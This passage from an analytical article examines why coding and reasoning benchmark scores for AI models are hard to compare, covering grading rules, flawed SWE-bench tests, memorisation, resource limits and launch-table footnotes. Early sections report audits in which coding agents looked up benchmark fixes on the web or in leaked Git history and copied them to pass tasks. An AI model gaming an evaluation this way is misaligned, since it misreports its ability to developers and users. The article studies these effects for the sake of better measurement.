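Removing the later commits affected some models more than others. None of the eight models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the leak raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by up to 6.9 points.

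### Answers on the open internet

An agent with web access can find the same fixes without the local history. The most detailed evidence comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had a model read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without telling it which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, Opus had found the fix or the corrected file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In another 9%, it had taken the fix from the Git history.

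Jain then repeated the test in a stricter setup that deleted the history before the agent started and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Opus 4.8 solved about 637 tasks in the ordinary setup, and according to the audit, 63% of those successes, or about 400, came from a retrieved fix. In the strict setup it solved only about 103 fewer. It could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of the looked-up tasks by itself, so copying raised its score by much less than the share of copied answers suggests.

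Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show what this does to a ranking:

| Model and effort | Ordinary setup | Strict setup | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort. Composer 2.5 ranks ninth in the ordinary setup and last in the strict one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from about 15 points to 6 in the strict setup, so more than half of the apparent improvement depended on access to the answers.

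The strict setup also removed legitimate help that a human developer would use, such as online documentation and the project's earlier history. Losing this help may explain part of the fall in scores, but it probably isn't the main cause, because Opus 4.6 lost the same help and its score barely changed. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt, since models looked for the fix more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

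Liu and Han's early runs showed that SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness as the benchmarks used in these experiments. Epoch AI closes both routes by blocking the network and deleting only the later history, but tests that need the internet then can't pass. Neither rule helps if the model memorised the fix in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists such memorisation among the reasons for dropping the benchmark.

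A sealed container can also hold hints. In one Multilingual task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program, using the copy of jq installed on the machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

### Memory and processor limits

The evaluator decides how much memory and processing power an agent's commands can use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports the company's results from varying these limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose makers recommend an amount of each resource for every task.

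The software that runs containers has one setting for the resources it guarantees to each container and another for the hard limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end an attempt. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, and the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, which ran on a service that lets containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

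Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold on the same tasks with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement to no limit. It gives these results for three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

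Tripling the resources prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Adding resources beyond that point reduced errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than two of those points must have come from something else.

Anthropic's explanation is that generous limits allow strategies that tight ones rule out, such as installing large packages or running test suites that use a lot of memory. In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory.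 Tight limits therefore favour models that use resources sparingly, while generous limits favour models that make good use of whatever is available, so two evaluators could rank the same models differently without either having made a mistake.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory levels, and the score rose steadily to 1.54 points above the baseline at five times the memory. Chance could explain this difference. If the model solved about 80% of the problems and run noise made up half of the variance, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points, and 1.54 points would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The steady rise makes a real effect more likely, and a small effect is plausible because these tasks need less memory.

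Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on agentic benchmarks unless the evaluators have documented and matched their resources. On SWE-bench Verified, differences in memory alone seem to account for only about half of that margin, but random error adds to this. Gupta and colleagues point out that the SWE benchmarks, unlike Terminal-Bench, don't specify limits on computing resources or time, so each evaluator has to choose them.

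Even explicit limits don't guarantee comparable scores. Gupta and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its memory and time limits, and found that removing them raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points across models. They report that most of the developers they covered publish scores from runs with the limits, but that Qwen publishes scores from runs without them. A reader comparing Qwen's score with another developer's would have to allow for a difference of that size.

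### Time limits

Time limits can make a slow agent look like an incapable one. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. Timeouts made up 68% of failures in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two scaffolds ran different models.

Buchanan and colleagues also compared two scaffolds for OpenAI's models, Codex and the benchmark's own basic scaffold, Terminus-2. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly in speed rather than ability. Tight time limits may also explain some of the large scaffold effects in other studies.

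A time limit also makes the score depend on how quickly the model's provider replies. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because the service slows down when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured the effect. Developers can reserve machines for their own tests, but outside evaluators usually can't. Epoch sets its limits on SWE-bench Verified in tokens, so slow replies don't use them up any faster.

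### Environments that change after release

Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and attempts to cheat its tests. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues reviewed all 89 tasks and found that 28 needed repair. Some had unfair tests. Twelve had broken at least in part because something external, such as a package, website or online service, had changed. Eight had inadequate environments, for example too little memory or time. Tasks with too few resources were repaired by providing at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needed.

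Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both the original benchmark and the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points and rankings by up to three places, but the overall order stayed much the same. Most of the change came from fairer tests, so these numbers overstate the effect of the environment alone. A better estimate comes from an earlier repair by the Chinese developer Z.ai, in which fixing only the environments changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points.

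Some evaluators make such repairs privately. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer of the Laguna coding models patched some containers and test programs, for example when an outside package service limited how often the tests could contact it. The developer also averaged four runs, because infrastructure faults can greatly change the score of a single run. These precautions are reasonable, but a score from privately repaired tasks isn't strictly comparable with one from the original tasks, even when both reports give the same benchmark name and number of tasks.

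## Graders: what counts as a correct answer

A reply to a GPQA question is often several paragraphs long, and an attempt at a SWE-bench task is a set of edits to code. A grader has to reduce each of them to a 1 or a 0. It can go wrong by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. If it rejects a share r of the correct answers and accepts a share a of the wrong ones, a model with a true success rate of p scores

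p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. A model that answers 10% of questions correctly then scores 14%, because most of its answers are wrong and the grader accepts some of them. A model that answers 96% correctly scores only 91.4%. Near the top of a ranking, most of the scoring error comes from rejected correct answers.

### Extracting a letter from a GPQA reply

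The strictest grading rules, such as one documented by AISBench, a code library for running benchmarks, accept only "Answer:" followed by a letter. More lenient rules have fallbacks. According to *ABCD* (2026), the public code for MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test, takes the last standalone capital letter in the reply as a last resort.

The table applies both kinds of rule to five possible endings of a reply when the correct option is B:

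| End of the reply | First "Answer:" plus letter | Last letter standing alone | A careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: B" | correct | correct | correct |
| "Option B fits best." | wrong | correct | correct |
| "Answer: C. No, the sign is off. Answer: B" | wrong | correct | correct |
| "B, because A and D are too small." | wrong | wrong | correct |
| "I can't decide between C and B." | wrong | correct | wrong |

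The strict rule rejects three correct answers. The lenient rule accepts two of them, but it also gives credit for a reply that contains no final choice. Some evaluators reduce such errors by cleaning up the reply before grading it. Liquid AI, for example, removes the model's thinking text before looking for a letter, so options rejected in that text aren't counted as the answer.

A small error in a grading rule can have a large effect on scores. AISBench's documentation prints the range of letters as `[A - D]`, with spaces, which is surely a typo for `[A-D]`. As written, the pattern matches A, D and a space, but not B or C. A grader that copied it would mark every model wrong on every question whose correct answer is B or C.

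*What the hell Is GPQA, anyway?* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's GPQA score for GPT-4o mini with EleutherAI's code library, whose prompt doesn't specify an answer format. On the 448-question version, the library's strict grading rule gave the model 0% and its flexible rule gave 12% for the same replies. Both scores are far below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so they mostly reflect the grading rules. With a different prompt and a language model as the grader, GPT-4o mini scored 33%, still below the 40.2% that OpenAI reported.

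A strict rule affects some models more than others. In the *ABCD* tests, over 95% of most models' replies matched the main rule, but only 70% to 80% of replies from two DeepSeek models did, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. Without fallback rules, those two models would have lost many points for formatting.

This is a much smaller problem for today's leading models on GPQA Diamond. A model that scores 96% can have lost at most 4 percentage points to unread answers, because the grader marks those answers wrong.

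### Refusals and cut-off replies

Some replies contain no answer because the model refused or ran out of tokens. Epoch AI marked such failures as wrong when it compared providers. *ABCD* chose a random option instead, and *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) left unreadable replies out of the calculation.

Suppose a model gives readable replies to 178 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and gets 160 right. On the 20 questions without a readable reply, it refuses or runs out of tokens. It scores 80.8% if the missing answers count as wrong, about 83.3% if the grader fills them in at random, and 89.9% if the grader leaves them out. Leaving them out would reward a model for refusing hard questions.

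*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* defends leaving out unreadable replies with a manual check of 500 replies. Only 1.3% were unreadable, so excluding them hardly affected the results. These replies gave contradictory answers, ran extremely long or repeated themselves endlessly, which the paper treats as genuine failures of the model. But if the model is to blame, marking the replies wrong seems more natural than excluding them.

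Technical failures should be handled differently because they provide no information about the model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes up to 30 automatic retries, after which a person reviews whatever still fails. The company doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures.

### Language models as graders

A model grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and judges whether the reply is correct. It can recognise "Option B fits best" as an answer and accept "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Some evaluators combine text rules with a model grader. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) applies a series of text rules, then has GPT-4o mini read the same reply, and uses the model's reading if the two disagree.

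Using a language model instead of a rule to extract answers can change a score by more than 30 percentage points. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 43.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when a strict rule extracted its answers, and 75.5% when a language model did.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of graders, covering replies from 36 small and mid-sized open models on 15 benchmarks. Its reference labels came from a large model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On GPQA, a text rule agreed with the reference labels on 68.0% of replies, while the best model grader agreed on 95.3%.

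The 68.0% agreement is even worse than it looks, because these models got most GPQA questions wrong and a grader that rejected every reply would probably have done about as well. A text-similarity score, another method in the comparison, seems to have rejected nearly every reply, and it also agreed 68.0% of the time.

The rule also distorted the ranking. Across the multiple-choice tests, it lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points, dropping the model about 18 places among the 36 tested. Gemma-3 4B lost no points and rose six places. Only half a point of Qwen's loss came from replies in which the rule found no answer. The rest came from comparing the extracted text with the answer key. For example, the rule might extract "B) 2.5 eV" and mark it wrong because it required exactly "B".

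Model graders also vary in accuracy. The smallest that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried without extra training, Qwen-3 0.6B, agreed with the reference on only 65.9% of GPQA replies. Accuracy stopped improving at around ten billion parameters, and letting the grader reason first didn't help. Even the best grader had an error rate of 4.7%, which would be too high for ranking models that score between 94% and 96%, unless the grader made far fewer mistakes on their replies.

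Open-ended questions often can't be graded by a fixed rule, so a model grades them, and the choice of that model becomes part of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis has GPT-4.1 grade HealthBench and GPT-5.4 grade its successor, HealthBench Professional. For its own test of office work, it uses three graders from three companies, which reduces the risk that a grader favours models from its own family. Each item on the marking scheme has the same grader for every model tested.

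An evaluator can also change its grader between versions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added grading instructions to a long-document test and corrected errors in its answer keys. It also changed the environment for a scientific programming test so that slow but correct code would no longer fail. These changes are improvements, but scores from before and after the update aren't comparable.

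Grading agents is also difficult because the grader often checks what they did rather than what they wrote. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the customers' requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, are impossible, and the right result is an unchanged booking. The grader therefore couldn't distinguish an agent that had applied the rules from one that had returned an empty reply.

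### How SWE-bench tests a patch

To check whether a model's patch fixes the problem without adding new bugs, the evaluator applies the patch and then the human programmer's changes to the test files. It runs those test files and uses a program to extract from the log which tests passed.

The evaluator runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, so it doesn't detect when a patch breaks something that only the project's other test files cover.

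The program that reads the log uses text rules much like those for GPQA. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these rules often failed when a test's log entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, the program recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting the rules changed the lists of expected results for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as correct.

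This procedure also helps explain why some prompts, including Epoch AI's, forbid changes to the tests. Editing a visible test can't help the model, because the evaluator supplies its own versions, and the edit may conflict with the human changes to the same file. The ban also discourages a model from loosening a failing test instead of repairing the code. Its drawback is that real pull requests usually include new tests, and SWE-bench gives no credit for writing them.

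### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's screening in 2024 didn't remove every unfair test. In February 2026, the company published an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

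| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of implementation that the issue doesn't specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour that the issue doesn't request | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint checks Python code, and one of its components, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which programmers use to state what kind of value a variable holds. If the code declares `a: str = None`, the user wants the diagram to show that `a` is a string.

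The human programmer solved this partly by writing a new function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the hidden test file begins by importing the function. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, or inside an existing function, the import fails. Python then stops before running any tests in the file, and the model scores 0 even if its diagrams are good.

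The tests for sympy task 18199 check more than the task description asks for. The human-written pull request fixed three separate problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the description mentions only one, a missing root at zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Brand and Denain based their lower estimate, 5% to 10%, on 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve. They judged 14 of these invalid by a deliberately strict standard. Both estimates depend on judgement, since reviewers can disagree about whether a competent programmer should have inferred a requirement. OpenAI also counted unclear descriptions, not only unfair tests.

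### Wrong patches that pass

In another sympy task, number 22714, creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off raises an error about imaginary coordinates, although the point has none. The human fix corrects the faulty check. One system's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the tests, but the library would then also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

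*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three leading systems that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The researchers first ran all the tests in each project, not just those in the files that the pull request had changed. They then had a language model write tests on which the system's patch and the human-written patch behaved differently, and found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they checked 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% of the 77 were certainly wrong.

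Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, went further. They had GPT-5 write tests for the code around each human fix, then produce plausible but faulty versions of the fix, and then add tests to catch those. They applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, and ran the additional tests from *UTBoost* on the same patches for comparison:

| Recheck | Passing patches rejected | Average fall in score |
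|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, all of the project's tests | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, with generated tests and manual review | about 11% | about 6 points |
| *UTBoost* tests, as rerun for *SWE-ABS* | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| *SWE-ABS* tests | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

With the *SWE-ABS* tests, the leading system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. All 30 systems changed rank.

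Flaws in both sets of tests may explain why their results differ twentyfold on the same patches. *UTBoost* found weak tests in only 26 tasks, so it probably missed many errors. *SWE-ABS* may have rejected some correct patches, because a manual inspection found that its new tests for 53 tasks demanded details specific to the human fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected those tests. Without these 53 tasks, the new tests reject 15.2% of the patches, and scores fall by an average of 11.2 points.

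Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first. The 25 rejected patches don't, so they would fail if someone had stored the password as a number. That could be a real bug, or the test could be what OpenAI's reviewers call a wide test, one that checks a requirement the issue never stated.

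The 19.8% is therefore best read as a high estimate. Wang, Pradel and Liu's figure of about 11% is more convincing because it rests partly on human judgement of individual patches, though it comes from only three systems, all from before 2026. It also fits an older manual review, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), which found that 12.75% of 251 patches written by GPT-4 in SWE-agent were wrong but passed the tests.

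### How models scored over 90% on a benchmark with 82 flawed tasks

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The record was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, so the benchmark seemed close to its ceiling. Claude Mythos 5 has since averaged 95.5%, or about 22 failures per run. Even if all of those failures were on flawed tasks, the model must have passed about 60 of the 82.

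One explanation is that many of the flaws make a task hard but not impossible. The reviewers described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and OpenAI chose tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of them in some runs. A thorough model can also pass some wide tests. If it rewrites the whole sympy function, for example, it might fix the two undisclosed problems along with the disclosed one.

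A model might also guess the required name by imitating the project's conventions. For example, `get_annotation` follows the same pattern as `get_visibility`, which the pylint test file imports from the same module. But if the chance of guessing right were 10% per task, a model would pass only about eight of the 82 tasks this way. To pass 60, it would need to guess right almost three times out of four, which is hard to believe when the requirement is truly arbitrary.

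The audit may also have been too strict. At the low end of Brand and Denain's estimate, only 5% of the tasks are impossible. The highest possible score would then be 95%, very close to the best scores.

The most worrying explanation is that models learned the public fixes in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a correct guess that such a parameter was added around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from Django's release notes or similar material, which it could have done without seeing the benchmark itself.

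OpenAI then tested for memorisation more widely. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the human-written fix and the tests, and had it question another model for 15 turns to find out what that model had memorised. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the questioned model revealed. In the worst cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples by hand.

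All three models tested had memorized some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file it came from. Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the fix for a Django task from the task's ID alone.

This proves that the models had seen some of the fixes in training, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it. OpenAI published examples but no count of the memorised tasks. It also reported that models do better on problems they have seen, but not by how much. A model that can recite a fix when GPT-5 prompts it skilfully may not recall it while working on the task, and even if it does, it might have solved the task without it.

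Memorisation undermines the benchmark on tasks with narrow tests. A capable model that has never seen the fix will usually fail such a task, while a less capable one that remembers the function's name can pass. The flawed tasks therefore favour models with more exposure to the answers, and they make up most of the difference between a score of 80% and one of 95%. Agents that look up the fix in the project's history or on the web get the same advantage.

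OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified for these reasons and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its test for memorization found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim. But the newer benchmark doesn't solve the grading problem. On 150 of its tasks, the *SWE-ABS* tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

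### Maintainers as graders

Software projects require more of a contribution than passing tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often project maintainers would accept patches that had passed the tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three repositories supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

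The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them on GitHub, including 265 that had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They decided whether to accept each one or request changes, gave a reason, and estimated its progress towards being acceptable. METR counted every patch that had failed the tests as rejected.

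Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' average acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their SWE-bench score (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

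The result holds even when the maintainers' standard is relaxed. METR also counted a patch as a success if its reviewer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test-based scores.

Reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, and the mix varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models. A test suite can't detect most style problems, so many of these rejections reflect a higher standard than passing the tests and don't contradict the test results.

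The size of the gap is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human patches, a small sample that METR's error margins don't account for. The true figure could easily be anything from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also varied a lot between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, which had a single reviewer.

METR found weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Scores from the tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that held the record when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the gap may not be growing.

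The reviews were also unrealistic in some ways. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and a reviewer might have recognised a human patch. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest models in the study are from 2025.

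METR's reviewers also examined 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the sample was small and not random. A task can also have an unfair test even if its failed patches are invalid.

### Grading on whether a change would be merged

Paying maintainers to review every attempt would be slow and expensive. The coding company Cognition has tried to build maintainers' standards into an automatic grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* presents the company's benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would be willing to merge. The grader checks correctness, style, and whether the change stays within scope. It also grades the quality of the tests the model writes, which SWE-bench does not.

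Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a grading method that combines hidden tests with a marking scheme written by maintainers. In version 2.0, which Artificial Analysis runs three times on 132 tasks, a language model judges the patch against the marking scheme. A patch that fails any "blocking" check scores zero.

This comes closer to the maintainers' decision than tests alone, but it adds a model grader's errors to those of the test suite. The blocking rule compounds these errors because a patch scores zero if it fails any blocking check. If a patch had to pass ten such checks, and the grader had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing it on each one, about 18% of acceptable patches would score zero.

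## When two published scores can be compared

Few readers see the replies, patches and grading code behind a score. They usually have only a table from a launch announcement, with a column for each model and some footnotes. Readers can compare some of the scores in such a table, but often not the ones that stand out most.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 and o3-mini on GPQA

In February 2025, three companies had new reasoning models with published GPQA Diamond scores. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* lists 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 84.6% for Grok 3 and 79.7% for o3-mini at high effort, which puts Claude ten questions ahead of o3-mini. That gap may not come from the models alone, because a scoring model picked Claude's answers from many samples, while o3-mini answered each question once. Grok 3's answers came from a majority vote. Another newsletter article, *Grok 3 Scales Up*, gives 85%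 for Grok 3 and 80% for o3-mini, and describes Grok 3's setting only as "a large but unspecified amount of computation".

A fair comparison needs a method for which all three models have a score. Majority voting won't do, because OpenAI (2025) mentions votes only for the mathematics chart in its o3-mini announcement. Single attempts will, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has all three scores in one row:

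| Model | Headline score | How the system chose the answer | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.8% | scoring model, equivalent of 256 samples | 78.2% |
| Grok 3 | 84.6% | majority vote of 64 | 80.2% |
| o3-mini (high) | 79.7% | one answer | 79.7% |

Claude drops from first place to last, and the spread shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.0, which is equivalent to four questions. Two single runs at this level would have to differ by about eight points to rule out chance, so the single-attempt scores don't support any ranking of the three models.

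Even the order of the last two is uncertain, because OpenAI has published a lower score for o3-mini. The text description of the GPQA chart in its launch post gives 77.0%, which would put o3-mini behind Claude. The descriptions of two other charts in the post also give lower scores than Google's table, with 83.6% instead of 87.3% on AIME 2024 and 48.9% instead of 49.3% on SWE-bench Verified. These descriptions could be left over from an earlier set of results. But OpenAI used 77.0% again in a later chart comparing o3-mini with its gpt-oss models, so a reader can't simply dismiss the lower score.

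An independent rerun also ended in a tie. In its *GPQA Benchmark*, Vals AI gave every model the same prompts and extracted the answers with the same rule. It averaged the scores from one run without solved examples and one with five. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scored 75.3% and o3-mini 75.0%, a difference of about half a question. Both scores are lower than the developers' own single-attempt figures, perhaps partly because the extraction rule accepts only a few exact phrasings.

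The best evidence for a difference between Claude and Grok comes from their scores without extended reasoning. In this mode, xAI reports 75.4% for Grok 3, and Anthropic reports 68.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 7.4-point gap is still too small, because a difference between two independent runs would need to be nearly nine points to count as real. If each model's result on every question were available, a paired comparison would lower that threshold to roughly six points, and Grok 3's lead might then count as real.

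Google's table can also mislead a reader who compares scores from different rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84.0% is the highest single-attempt score, 3.8 points ahead of Grok 3's. It appears to rank third only when compared with the headline scores of Claude and Grok 3, which are not single-attempt scores.

The SWE-bench Verified row of the same table gives 63.8% for Gemini and 70.3% for Claude, without labels for single and multiple attempts. According to a note in the model card, Google's scaffold made several attempts at each task, and the model then rescored them. Gemini's 63.8% should therefore be compared with Claude's reranked 70.3%, which is 6.5 points higher, rather than with Claude's single-attempt score of 63.7%. When Google DeepMind later separated the two methods, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.6% with a single attempt, about four points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was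 ahead by either method, although the companies used different scaffolds and Claude's score covers only 489 tasks.

### Reading the GPT-6 Astra launch table

By late 2026, launch tables had many more footnotes. OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with its own GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Several notes disclose that the models in a row didn't take the same test:

| Benchmark | What the footnote discloses | What it does to the comparison |
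|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra ran with two changed memory settings | the other models' scores come from a different harness |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Astra got extra instructions on writing clean, mergeable code | effect unknown |
| BenchCAD | Claude's scores come from a version with three modifications | effect unknown |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude's scores use the official settings, not Anthropic's modified tasks and grading | makes the scores easier to compare |
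| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, and Opus 5 answered what Fable 5.1 refused | the same grading, but one column combines two models |
| ExploitGym | OpenAI's models had no six-hour limit, and the Fable scores come from Mythos | little effect from the time limit, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing so much, but readers can rarely use a footnote to correct a score. On BenchCAD, Astra scored 95.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.3%. Anthropic's modifications could have raised or lowered Claude's score, and only a rerun with both models on the same version would show by how much.

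The FrontierCode instructions are another difficult case. They tell the model to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity, and the grader checks for much the same things. OpenAI took similar wording from its Codex product's instructions and says it didn't optimise the prompt for the test. The scores may therefore be a fair guide to how Astra performs in Codex, but they are a poor basis for comparing it with models that didn't get the instructions.

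The GPQA Diamond row has no footnote. It lists 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 93.7% for both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, and 92.6% for Claude Fable 5. The scores span 3.4 points, or about seven questions. If each score comes from a single run, that gap is too small to distinguish even the first model from the last without the results on each question. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, the prompt, the grading rule, the effort setting behind each score, or which of the rivals' figures it measured itself.

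A general note explains that each score is the highest a model achieved at any effort setting. Picking the best of several scores favours lucky runs. Suppose three settings were equally good, OpenAI ran each once, and run noise made up half of the variance. The highest score would then be about 0.9 points too high on average, more than Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaging several runs at each setting would reduce this bias, as would comparing all models at one setting chosen in advance.

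The two rows from Artificial Analysis may be the most comparable in the table, because the company ran every model itself. Astra ranks fourth of six on the company's Intelligence Index, with 61.2 against 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, and third of the five models with scores on its Coding Agent Index. Astra comes first in most of the other rows, so its rank depends heavily on which rows a reader looks at. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's own tests favour Astra, because the two indexes combine different tasks from the rest of the table.

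A score may also be missing from a table because the model refused to answer. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry tests because the models refuse most of the questions. Counting refusals as failures would have given them very low scores that revealed little about their knowledge. But a scientist choosing a model for biology or chemistry needs to know about the refusals, and a dash in the table doesn't show them.

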